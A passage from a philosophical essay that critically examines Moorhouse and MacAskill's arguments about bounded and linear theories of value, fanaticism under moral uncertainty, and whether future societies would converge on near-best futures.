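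Someone could avoid the issue by counting only the places that their own actions can affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the appealing idea that people should make the world as a whole better. It can also bring people with the same values into conflict. Suppose two average utilitarians, Ann and Ben, each count only people who live after their own choice. Ann goes first and can create either one person with a wellbeing of 0, who dies before Ben chooses, or one with a wellbeing of −1, who lives after Ben chooses. Ben can then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

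If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben can ignore that life and will choose the one person at 6, for an average of 3 by Ann's count. If Ann creates the person at −1, Ben will choose the three people at 5, for an average of 3.5. So Ann creates the unhappy person, even though both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

### Limits on the difference humanity makes

The other way to apply a limit is to cap only the value that humanity adds to the universe. If the cap is low enough, common-sense utopia could achieve most of the value possible under it, however many aliens exist. Moorhouse and MacAskill's general objection to these views is that they violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. It is hard to see why anyone who cares how good the universe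 is should choose the dominated option.

A coin toss shows how the conflict arises. Suppose that the rest of the universe is worth 0 if the coin lands heads and 10 if it lands tails. Humanity's steady option adds 10 either way, so the universe ends up worth 10 or 20. Its uneven option adds 21 after heads and nothing after tails, so the universe ends up worth 21 or 10. Both options give a 50% chance of 10, but the uneven option dominates because its other outcome is 21 rather than 20. A view that values humanity's contribution *d* at *d*/(*d* + 1) gives the steady option a certain score of 0.91 and the uneven one an average of only 0.48, so it favours the option that is worse for the universe.

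A defender could answer that what matters is humanity's own contribution. This view is consistent, but it no longer concerns how good the universe is as a whole. Someone who does care about the whole cannot easily avoid long shots by giving up expected value and relying on stochastic dominance alone. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) argues that when people are very uncertain about how much value the world already contains, dominance can also require some long shots. On its conservative estimate, anyone who adds up value across individuals should favour an action that raises the chance of 10^52 future lives by significantly more than one in a billion, if that action also has the higher expected value.

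### Counting goods and bads separately

Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask how these views treat bad things such as suffering. One possibility is to apply separate limits to the total of goods and the total of bads, then subtract the second result from the first. They find this the more natural method, and argue that it makes even a tiny proportion of bads ruinous.

Let one unit be the amount of good in common-sense utopia, and let *g* units of good be worth *g*/(*g* + 1). Common-sense utopia is then worth 0.5, halfway to the limit of 1. Treat bads in the same way, so that one star system of misery is worth −0.5. Now imagine a civilisation around all 10^22 reachable stars, where all but one of the systems are as good as common-sense utopia and the last is equally bad. Its goods are worth almost exactly 1 and its bads −0.5, leaving 0.5. One bad part in 10^22 has removed half the value, and any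 more would put the civilisation below the mostly-great threshold. The same share of the world's wealth, about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent. (The essay puts it at less than a ten-millionth of a cent, which would be right for a dollar.)

The result is less strange in absolute terms. If each star system has a hundred billion inhabitants, one part in 10^22 is a hundred billion miserable lives, about as many as all the humans who have ever lived. Someone who thinks that a hundred billion happy lives are half of all the good there could be might well think that a hundred billion miserable lives are half of all the bad.

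More strangely, the same society gets worse as it spreads. Suppose that one part in a billion of common-sense utopia is bad. Around one star, this hardly matters, and the society is still worth about 0.5. Copied around 10^22 stars, it contains 10^13 star systems' worth of bads, so the totals for goods and bads are both almost at their limits and cancel out. The view is therefore fussy if civilisations usually spread through space, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, but it could be easygoing if they usually don't.

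Raising the limits makes the view more tolerant of bads. The table uses the same kind of curve but varies how many good star systems it takes to get halfway to the limit. Each value is a fraction of the value of a future in which every reachable star system is good.

| Good star systems needed to get halfway to the limit | Value of one good star system | Share of good systems needed for half the value, if the rest are empty | Share of bad systems that removes half the value, if the rest are good |
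|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 10^22 | 1 in 10^22 |
| 10^20 | about 10^−20 | about 1% | about 1% |
| 10^22 | about 2 × 10^−22 | about 33% | about 23% |
| No limit (linear view) | 10^−22 | 50% | 25% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that higher limits only make these views approximately linear, and therefore fussy for the reasons given earlier. The second row, with a halfway point of 10^20, is an exception. On that view, humanity needs to make ideal use of only about 1% of the stars, and can let nearly 1% go badly wrong. Such a view could be easygoing unless typical uses of resources are less than a hundredth as good as the best.

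But it loses most of what made a limit attractive. Common-sense utopia is again worth almost nothing, and the 0.001% gamble is far better than getting that utopia for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill call views with higher limits under-motivated for similar reasons, and the criticism seems fair here.

### Subtracting bads from goods first

The alternative is to subtract the bads from the goods and then apply the limit to whatever is left. On the original curve, this gives 0.9 to a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and 0.83 to a future with 5 units of good and no bads. Counting goods and bads separately gives the first future only 0.41, because the single bad unit lowers its value by 0.5. If one subtracts first, a civilisation spread across 10^22 stars could let a tenth of them go badly wrong and still be almost at the limit. Of the kinds of view in their classification, this is the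 only one that Moorhouse and MacAskill accept is probably easygoing.

They object that a tiny change can determine whether a future is mostly great. Suppose a million galaxies of bads exactly cancel an equal or larger number of galaxies of goods, so that the whole is worth no more than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the future mostly great. This is odd, but it happens only when goods and bads cancel almost perfectly across millions of galaxies, which is true of hardly any likely future. The example is evidence against the theory, but it makes little difference to how the theory ranks the futures that people should expect.

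A more serious problem concerns very bad futures. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes one in which the whole solar system supports beings who live long, excruciating lives. A new technology could either end civilisation painlessly before this begins or create ten times as many of these beings. If ten times as many sufferers is ten times as bad, using the technology is worthwhile only if the chance of creating the larger population is below 10%. MacAskill and Assadi find this plausible, and think a hellish future could always be made twice as bad by making it bigger, in which case badness would have no limit.

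If goodness is capped near common-sense utopia and badness isn't capped, the worst feasible future is about 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. Humanity's survival would then be bad in expectation if the chance of that worst future exceeded about one in 10^22. Extinction might still be worse if aliens would then settle the same region and were more likely than humans to create a hell. If badness is capped too, a great deal more suffering would make a world already close to the lower limit only slightly worse, so it could be worth risking vast amounts of suffering for an even chance of enough good to cancel the existing bad.

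Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that the most plausible easygoing view is so likely to favour extinction. Yet the problem is worse if one counts goods and bads separately and sets no limit on badness, which they call perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view. Goods can then contribute at most 1, so a civilisation of 10^22 stars with two bad star systems is worse than extinction. If one subtracts bads from goods first, the same civilisation is almost ideal. The danger of favouring extinction is therefore a reason to doubt limits on goodness in general, not to prefer the fussy version to the easygoing one.

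### A limit for each kind of experience

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill defends a bounded view that escapes some of these objections. It is a draft theory from joint work with Tarsney, and MacAskill doesn't claim that people should believe it outright. The view starts from the idea that variety matters in itself. In a world of very different people with excellent lives, raising everyone to the level of the happiest would be better for them. Most theories of population ethics also hold that only the number of people at each level of wellbeing matters, so the improved world is exactly as good as one with the same number of copies of the happiest person. These theories therefore imply that the world of copies is better than the original varied world, which MacAskill finds hard to believe.

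MacAskill compares the possible kinds of experience to points on a colour wheel in a dark room. Each good experience lights its own point and a small area around it. The first few experiences of a kind brighten the area noticeably, but near-duplicates eventually add very little. Bad experiences light a separate wheel, and the value of the world is the total brightness of the first wheel minus that of the second. Value has a limit because the wheel has a limited area to light.

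This gives a reason for the limit besides the wish to avoid fanaticism. An argument for fanaticism starts with a very good outcome and swaps it for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much wellbeing, which seems an improvement. After 50,000 similar swaps, the chance of getting anything good is about 2 × 10^−22. Forethought's essay gives a principled reason to stop swapping when the only way to get ten times as much wellbeing is to add near-copies of experiences that already exist in abundance.

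The view also weakens the argument that one bad part in 10^22 removes half the value. A star system filled with a single kind of suffering could cancel only the small area of the wheel that this suffering covers. But the view is not clearly easygoing. Endless copies of one blissful mind would cover almost none of the wheel. A free society with many cultures would do better, though how much better depends on how many valuable experiences are unlike anything a human can have. If human experience covers only a millionth of the wheel, common-sense utopia would still fall far short. The best defence of a limit on value therefore makes waste and rare bads matter less, but a near-best future may then require a range of experience that ordinary people would never think to seek.

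### Does the classification cover enough?

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are unlikely to be correct, partly because they are only a "narrow slice" of the possible views. But the number of views in a classification is a poor guide to their plausibility, since someone could divide linear views into a hundred types without making any of them more likely to be true. The judgement that common-sense utopia is most of the way to the best possible future is also evidence for easygoing views, the only ones that agree with it.

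Their objections to each branch matter more than the count. But linear views face an equally serious objection, because they imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future is vastly better than a guaranteed utopia. A reasonable person could weigh these objections and still give easygoing views a substantial probability. How someone should act when unsure which view is right is a further problem.

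The classification also leaves out views on which some futures, such as one of monks and one of explorers, can't be compared. Forethought's essay acknowledges that these views aren't obviously unreasonable, and mentions a result by the philosopher Erik Carlson that some of them still allow value to be measured on a scale with meaningful ratios. Incomparability could make the target wider, because a civilisation that reached either future might have no better alternative. But this applies only to choices between different kinds of good. A single planet of flourishing explorers still falls short if a galaxy of them is better.

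Other people reject impartial goodness and think that morality concerns what people owe to each other. MacAskill replies that even they need some substitute for it, or they couldn't explain why a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion slightly unhappy people. That seems right, but the substitute may only rank futures. Someone can be sure that the torture is worse and still be unable to say whether common-sense utopia achieves 1% or 80% of the value that was possible.

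Finally, many people feel that at some point we have enough. They may mean that benefits to a person stop mattering once that person has enough. Tarsney and Thomas treat such views as additive, so each extra person with a good enough life can still add as much value as the last, and a single solar system remains a tiny fraction of what was possible. These views are therefore not easygoing about scale. If people mean instead that the world as a whole can be good enough, they are putting a low limit on the value of the difference humanity makes, and they have to choose how to count the bads. Or they may mean only that nobody has a duty to keep improving an already wonderful world. They could then accept all of Moorhouse and MacAskill's arguments about value and still see no obligation to pursue more of it.

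## What if we are unsure which moral view is right?

Averaging the answers of different moral views doesn't settle how far common-sense utopia falls short, though it seems natural for someone who finds both linear and bounded views plausible. Moorhouse and MacAskill show why with an example in which a person gives equal credence to three utilitarian views. The linear view sets no limit on how good or bad the future can be, the upper-bounded view limits only how good it can be, and the doubly bounded view limits both. "Dystopia" here means the worst feasible future.

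| Future | Linear view | Doubly bounded view | Upper-bounded view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dystopia | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. On these figures it just counts as mostly great.

### No common unit

Taking this average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, but nothing in the views implies that. A view's numbers only represent how it ranks gambles. Multiplying all of one view's numbers by 10,000 doesn't change its rankings, but it gives that view 10,000 times as much influence on the average.

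The exchange rate can decide what to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options:

- The safety-focused option gives a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction.
- The upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

If we count a near-best future as 1 for simplicity, the linear view gives the safety-focused option a value of 0.05 and the upside-focused option 0.6. The doubly bounded view gives them 0.77 and 0.6. The upper-bounded view gives them 0.77 and −999.3, because the upside-focused option's 10% chance of −10,000 outweighs everything else.

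If extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1 on every view, the averages are 0.53 for the safety-focused option and −333 for the upside-focused option, which makes the upside-focused option far worse than extinction. This result depends entirely on the figure of −10,000. Someone who dropped the upper-bounded view and split their credence between the other two would prefer the upside-focused option, by 0.60 to 0.41.

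A second method equalises variance. It assigns fixed probabilities to the possible outcomes, called a prior, and rescales each moral view so that the values of those outcomes have the same standard deviation under every view. This is meant to ensure that choices in general are not higher-stakes on one view than on another. Using this method, Moorhouse and MacAskill find that the two options are close, with safety slightly ahead.

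One simple prior that gives this result puts 20% on the best feasible future, 40% on common-sense utopia, 39% on extinction and 1% on dystopia. The standard deviation is about 0.4 on the linear view and 995 on the upper-bounded view, so rescaling cuts the upside-focused option's huge disadvantage on the upper-bounded view to about 1. But the result depends heavily on the prior. If the prior puts 5% on dystopia and 35% on extinction, the disadvantage shrinks to less than half of that, and the upside-focused option wins. Oddly, a 10% chance of dystopia counts less against an option when the prior makes dystopia more likely.

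The third method compares views in pairs. Twice as much suffering is twice as bad on both the linear and the upper-bounded view, so a given amount of suffering is plausibly equally bad on both. If its limit on goods were lowered towards zero, the upper-bounded view would become negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts. Utilitarians and negative utilitarians seem to agree about how bad suffering is. Dystopia is −1 on the linear view and −10,000 on the upper-bounded view, so one linear unit must equal 10,000 upper-bounded units. The two bounded views differ only over bads, so they plausibly share a unit for goods. Multiplying the linear view's numbers by 10,000 therefore puts all three views on one scale. The upside-focused option then scores 6,000 on the linear view, which easily outweighs its −999 on the upper-bounded view.

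Scores in this table are comparable only within a row. The last column gives the average value of common-sense utopia as a share of the average value of the best feasible future.

| Method | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Common-sense utopia as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix extinction and the best | 0.53 | −333 | 53% |
| Equalise variance, 1% dystopia in the prior | 0.61 | 0.59 | 38% |
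| Equalise variance, 5% dystopia in the prior | 0.52 | 0.64 | 38% |
| Compare in pairs | 167 | 1,667 | 0.03% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the method of fixing the values of extinction and the best feasible future because it depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best feasible future always has a value of 1, that discovery makes a single flourishing planet worth less than a billionth of its former value on the linear view, while its value on a low-bounded view hardly changes. A person choosing between two ways to help that planet would then have to ignore the linear view, which seems absurd. Equalising variance avoids this problem only if the prior stays the same after the discovery.

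### Should linear views count for more?

Under both of the methods that Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible for comparing value across moral views, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the linear view than on the bounded ones. They infer that linear views should determine most choices between options better than extinction, and that the fairest ways of handling the uncertainty are therefore fussy too. But they call such comparisons "very thorny" and don't want to push strong conclusions.

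How much this supports the shortfall claim depends on the method. Only the pairwise method produces an enormous shortfall. When variance is equalised in the example, common-sense utopia still has 38% of the value of the best future, which is too low to count as mostly great but is not a small fraction.

One argument for that method is that, after rescaling, common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the linear view and 0.8 on the bounded views, so the views value goods on a familiar scale similarly and differ over how much vastly larger amounts would add. But someone could instead hold that humanity's whole potential is equally important on each view, and that on a bounded view a small society can achieve most of it. This would bring back the first method, which depends on the size of the universe. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) argues more generally that people can reasonably compare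 moral theories in many different ways, so moral uncertainty doesn't lead straightforwardly to particular practical conclusions.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention an argument that linear views should count for very little. Suppose that supporters of a linear view and a bounded view have to share influence before they know how large the universe is. It is equally likely to be small, with 1 unit of value attainable, or large, with 1,000 units. The bounded side cares equally about both cases, because it could reach its limit in either. If each side starts with half the influence in both cases, both would gain if the linear side gave up all its influence in the small universe in exchange for three-quarters of the influence in the large one. The linear side's expected value would rise from about 250 to 375, and the bounded side's would rise from 0.5 to 0.625, counting its limit as 1.

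If physics allows universes where far more value is attainable than in ours, perhaps infinitely more, then ours is one of the small ones, and the linear side would have bargained away its influence over it. But nobody made this deal, and it isn't clear why a hypothetical one should bind anybody. Still, the argument shows that a moral view with higher stakes need not have more influence over the choices people actually face.

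### The charge of fanaticism

Giving linear views more weight also gives more weight to their fanaticism. If common-sense utopia fills a single star system, they rate a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, about 10^17 times higher than a guarantee of that utopia. (The example's figure of 0.0001 hides this, because it makes the guarantee better than the gamble.)

It might seem that any sensible theory should avoid this result. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that avoiding it has a price. They use the same chain of 50,000 swaps as the argument for fanaticism that MacAskill's saturation view is meant to block. Every swap looks like an improvement, but the last one leaves almost no chance of getting anything. Any theory of how good such gambles are must therefore have at least one of three features:

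- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- Recklessness: for any guaranteed payoff and any probability, however tiny, some larger payoff at that probability is better than the guarantee.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Few people want to give up transitivity, so the choice is mainly between timidity and recklessness. A view that ranks gambles by expected value is timid if it puts an upper limit on value and reckless if it doesn't.

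Timidity leads to strange choices at ordinary odds. Suppose that ten billion happy years would bring a person very close to the upper limit on value. One coin toss gives them ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives them 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. On a bounded view, the extra second of misery can outweigh all the extra happy years.

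Beckstead and Thomas also describe a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The raffle is then changed so that a win has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. This looks like a clear gain. After a thousand similar changes, each multiplying the main prize by ten and removing one life from the failure case, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone with a timid view of saving lives might have to deny that this is better than the original raffle, and would then have to reject one of the changes.

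Even bounded views can favor long shots. Suppose historians in a utopia are almost sure that the past was wonderful too, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was wonderful, total value is already close to its upper limit, and benefiting everyone alive adds almost nothing. On these views, it can therefore be better to benefit a few people if the conspiracy theory is true than to benefit everyone alive if it is false.

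Recklessness has its own problems. It allows a gamble to be better than each of its possible prizes, so a person would swap any prize they won for a new ticket. And if a tiny chance of some huge finite good is better than a guaranteed utopia, the same tiny chance of an infinite good must be better too. A reckless person would therefore give up any finite good for the slightest chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas don't say which option is less bad. The 0.001% gamble is a serious problem for linear views, but adopting a limit to avoid it creates comparable problems.

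Someone unsure between the two kinds of view can still end up favoring long-shot gambles, because a linear view can dominate the average even at a tiny credence. Suppose they give a linear view a credence of one in a billion and use a scale on which common-sense utopia is worth about 1 on every view. The 0.001% gamble is worth 10^17 on the linear view, which adds 10^8 to the gamble's average value, compared with an average of about 1 for common-sense utopia. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who handles moral uncertainty by expected utility must be reckless if they have any credence in recklessness. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, likewise finds that treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts raises the problem of fanaticism.

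### Must we take the gamble?

Forethought's essay replies that rating a gamble highly doesn't commit anyone to taking it. This answers the objection that linear views require people to risk extinction, but it doesn't make the high rating more believable, and the shortfall claim depends on that rating.

Some philosophers also think that ratings should guide choices more closely. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that each decision belongs to a longer series, and that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value over the whole series. This argument has little force against someone who refuses the 0.001% gamble, because the gamble succeeds only about once in 100,000 attempts and the first failure ends the series.

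A more radical response is to stop using formal decision theory when huge values lead it into paradox. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues that people can do this without being irrational. But we measure the value of common-sense utopia by comparing it with gambles between extinction and the best feasible future. Anyone who rejects the theory for such high-stakes gambles also loses the usual meaning of the claim that common-sense utopia achieves only a small fraction of the possible value.

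In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney looks for a rule that keeps the ordinary uses of expected value, and proposes that people may choose any option that no alternative stochastically dominates. By itself, this rule permits almost anything. It becomes much stricter for people who care about the total value in the world and are unsure how much value there is already, an uncertainty Tarsney calls background uncertainty.

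Suppose an act has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death, and the alternative is to do nothing. For any given level of total value in the world, success lifts the world to that level if the total would otherwise have been up to two lives short. Failure drops the world below that level if the total would otherwise have been less than one life above it. Success and failure are equally likely, but the range of totals where success helps is twice as wide as the range where failure hurts. If the background probabilities are spread out enough, the act therefore raises the chance of reaching every level, so it dominates doing nothing.

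The spread need not be large. Tarsney considers an act with a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. The act has positive expected value if the chance of saving them is above 25%. If the agent is 95% sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of a central estimate, with probability falling off exponentially on both sides, dominance requires the act once the chance of saving them is above about 25.2%.

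Tiny probabilities are different because a gamble that succeeds with probability *p* can't raise the chance of reaching any level of value by more than *p*, however large the prize. Giving up a guaranteed benefit lowers the chance of reaching some levels by an amount that depends only on the size of the benefit and the spread of the background. If *p* is small enough, the gamble can't dominate the guaranteed benefit, and people may refuse it even if its expected value is far higher.

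A 0.001% chance is probably not small enough for Tarsney's rule to permit refusing the gamble. With the same kind of curve, the gamble on a near-best future dominates a guaranteed common-sense utopia once the 95% range extends about 300,000 common-sense utopias either side of the central estimate. Someone who thinks the universe may contain millions of alien civilisations could easily be that uncertain, and if they add up value across the universe, the rule requires them to prefer the gamble. If the chance were only 10^−20, the gamble would still have about a hundred times the expected value of the guarantee, but the range would have to be 10^15 times wider for the gamble to dominate, so the rule would permit people to refuse it.

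Real choices rarely involve a guaranteed utopia. Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that people who work to prevent extinction slightly change a probability that is neither tiny nor close to 1. Suppose a good future is worth 100,000 and a bad one 0. One option gives a 49.999% chance of the good future and adds 1 unit of value whatever happens. The other gives a 50.001% chance of the good future and adds nothing. The second has the higher expected value, 50,001 versus 50,000, and neither of its outcomes is improbable. A limit on value far above 100,000 would hardly change this comparison, and ignoring tiny probabilities wouldn't change it at all.

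Tarsney proves that a general ban on giving up sure gains for such small shifts in probability conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences shouldn't be circular, that any outcome could be made better or worse, and a dominance principle. Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should instead allow incomplete preferences, so that a person need not prefer either option or regard them as equally good. For someone with such preferences, a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction may be neither better nor worse than common-sense utopia across a wide range of odds, so common-sense utopia would have no single value on the scale.

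## Would future people steer towards the best futures anyway?

If a fussy moral view is correct, only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, but such a future could still be likely if people aim for it. Few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Moorhouse and MacAskill begin *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the third essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, with this comparison, then consider three cases. In the first, most people work out what is best and pursue it. In the second, only a minority does so, and it trades with everyone else. In the third, nobody does so, but the best comes about as a by-product of other aims.

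Aiming at what is best here means being willing to change course on learning that something else matters more. Someone who protects forests in order to do whatever is best would stop on learning this, but someone who protects them out of love for forests would carry on. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a narrow target usually requires people who would change course, because a person devoted to a fixed cause reaches the target only if the cause happens to be the right one.

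### What if most people come to agree?

Moral convergence means that people with different starting points come to hold the same moral view and act on it. If they converged on the correct view, it might hardly matter who was in charge. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, report that a surprising number of people, some of them antirealists, expect something like this. These people think that even a world ruled by one person would have quite a good chance of a near-best future.

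One reason to expect convergence is that people already agree about a lot. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many apparent moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so this agreement is weak evidence of what people would want once they had plenty of both. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two groups who each list improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists might begin with eliminating easily cured diseases and ending extreme poverty, and share many later items. The lists could still diverge where one group's best future rules out the other's.

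Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and views that are close together now may end up very far apart after much more of it. In a footnote to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a two-dimensional random walk, with every moral view starting from the same point. The expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. Moorhouse conceded to a commenter that the choice of two dimensions was arbitrary, but views would drift apart in any number of dimensions.

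But the model assumes that nothing draws the views together, which is the point in dispute. Suppose that each step also moves each view 1% of the way towards a common point. After a million steps, a typical view would be about 7 steps from that point. Without the pull, it would be about 1,000 steps from where it began. The random walk therefore illustrates what happens if reflection has no common destination, but it isn't evidence that reflection has none.

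Moral progress is another reason for hope. Attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have improved over the past few centuries, at least by modern standards. In the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries, values become more secular and more concerned with self-expression as societies grow richer. Even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies. But people who grew up with modern values will naturally see history as progress towards them. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Douglas Hofstadter's description of friends standing along a beach at sunset, where each sees the line of glints on the water pointing straight at them and feels lucky to be standing in that spot.

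The causes of the trend may not last either. If liberal values spread because they suit industrial economies, they could lose that advantage once human labour has no economic value. The trend itself is also uncertain. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that Western countries and the rest of the world had moved further apart over 40 years on matters such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite this result without having checked it, and warn that changes in values are hard to measure. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that even a real historical trend towards agreement would not be enough to defend moral realism. A defence would also need to show how the agreement came about, since people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to good arguments.

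Progress by one standard can be regress by another. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the United States would now have over a billion people, so a total utilitarian might regard the turn to small families as an enormous loss. Much past progress also came from people who protested on their own behalf. Chickens, which humans slaughter at a rate of about 200 million a day, can't do that, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

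Advice from superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, might succeed where human philosophers have failed. The AI could correct factual errors, point out mistakes in reasoning that people would recognise as mistakes, and even simulate millions of years of a person's own reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this but doubt that most people would follow the results. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out their plans rather than whether to change them. Someone who suspects that after ages of reflection they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger might still buy their partner a birthday present. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may also have no effect on them in an afternoon, just as it would be hard to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

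Wealth could make people more generous. Suppose that the satisfaction someone gets from spending on themselves grows with the logarithm of the amount, while every dollar spent on others adds the same satisfaction as the last. If another dollar is equally satisfying either way once personal spending reaches $1 million, this person will keep the first $1 million and give away the rest, which is half of a $2 million fortune and 99.9% of a $1 billion one. Future people may be millions of times richer than people today, so even a weak wish to do good could eventually lead them to devote almost all resources to it.

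But some selfish wants may never fade. A person might want to collect galaxies, have twice as many blissful copies of themselves, or build larger monuments than a rival has. People will tend to spend resources on whichever wants fade most slowly, and these need not be altruistic. As evidence, Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, earn around $800 billion a year from it, and give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. They note in a footnote, however, that billionaires reinvest most of their income, and that giving may be 20–50% of what they spend, which is much closer to what we would expect if selfish wants do fade.

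Patient people might also come to own most of the world's wealth without persuading anyone. Someone who cares about future generations has more reason to save than someone who wants to consume now. If patient savers start with 1% of all wealth and their wealth grows by 4% a year while everyone else's grows by 2%, they will own about 7% of the total after a century and over 99% after five centuries. That is too slow if people make the decisive choices within decades. Patience is also compatible with almost any goal, including selfish and misguided ones.

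### Does it help if there are moral facts?

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against convergence is meant to work whether or not moral realism is true. Realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and antirealists deny this. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that realism makes agreement more likely, but they doubt that people would act on what they agreed. If antirealism is true, they argue, people's moral views would be closer to what they already want, but there would be little reason for everyone's views to converge.

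If there are moral facts, careful thinkers might discover them as they discover mathematical facts. But the facts may be strange, and acting on them may require sacrifices. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, MacAskill said that people will sometimes oppose what is in fact best because those alive or in power would have to make these sacrifices.

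Philosophers also disagree about how moral belief motivates people. Internalists think anyone who really believes stealing is wrong is at least somewhat less willing to steal. If they are right, people may avoid learning facts that would make them want to give up what they enjoy, much as some avoid lectures about charity. Externalists think a person could hold the belief and not care. If they are right, everyone might agree about what is best and still do something else. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to people who believe they ought to donate but don't. These examples show that motivation can fail, but not that it would fail for everyone. Some people have given up meat or a large part of their income because an argument persuaded them to, and even a small minority of such people could matter if they can trade with others.

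In discussing antirealism, Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism. The simplest version is that one outcome is better than another if you prefer it. Future society can't converge on everyone's present preferences, because these conflict. A more sophisticated subjectivist cares about what they would prefer after ideal reflection. But if there are no objective standards, each person has to decide what counts as ideal, including how much to trust their intuitions over a simple theory and how far from their starting point they are willing to go.

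Even people who nearly agree about ethics may disagree about which future is best. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still differ about what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such open questions free parameters. On the first question, they quote the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common.

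How much trouble these questions cause depends on how many there are and how closely people's answers match. Suppose two people have to agree on 20 independent questions. If reflection leads them to the same answer on each question 90% of the time, they will agree on all 20 only about 12% of the time. At 99%, that rises to about 82%. Moorhouse and MacAskill make it plausible that there are many open questions, but they have no way to count them or measure how closely people's answers would match after reflection.

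An antirealist could reply that everyone is drawn to some mental states and repelled by others, which gives people a shared target. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that people often value experiences they aren't drawn to, such as leaving their comfort zone, and enjoy sad films and punishing exercise. Several commenters gave them a different reply, saying that even after reflection they would still want other people's wishes to be fulfilled. This reply is more promising, because people can care about each other's wishes without sharing them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these commenters underestimate how much reflection could change everyone, and compare them to a six-year-old who is confident that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

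People who find the dispute over moral facts confusing can instead ask how far views would converge. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) treats realism and antirealism as the two ends of a spectrum. If people have to restate their values to fit a new understanding of the world, small differences in how they do so might leave nearly identical values far apart, or very different values might turn out to be about aspects of the same thing. Its author has defended the divergent end. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* proposes replacing the question of whether morality is real with empirical questions about how people reason, such as whether they value particular things or ways of deliberating. Psychologists could use AI to help investigate these questions, which may not be easy.

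### Why some people expect more agreement

One commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* expects a lot of convergence because false beliefs tend not to survive reflection. The commenter thinks that Catholicism is false and that a mind can keep believing it only by avoiding certain simple true thoughts, so a Catholic and a hedonistic utilitarian would stop disagreeing if they reflected enough. But the commenter calls this a relatively easy case. The disagreement depends on a belief about what exists, and correcting such beliefs needn't settle how much variety is worth or how many people there should be.

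A reader, OscarD, made a different case in the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary. As people become richer and happier, and fewer suffer abuse in childhood, more of them may have the time and emotional capacity to think about ethics. Most people might never look for moral truth, but a few would, and they could gradually influence the rest over many generations. Moorhouse replied that thinking about ethics still competes with other leisure activities, as the behaviour of the very rich suggests, and that false moral views may spread more easily than true ones. OscarD answered that truth-seekers would still push others somewhat towards the truth even if truth and persuasiveness were unrelated.

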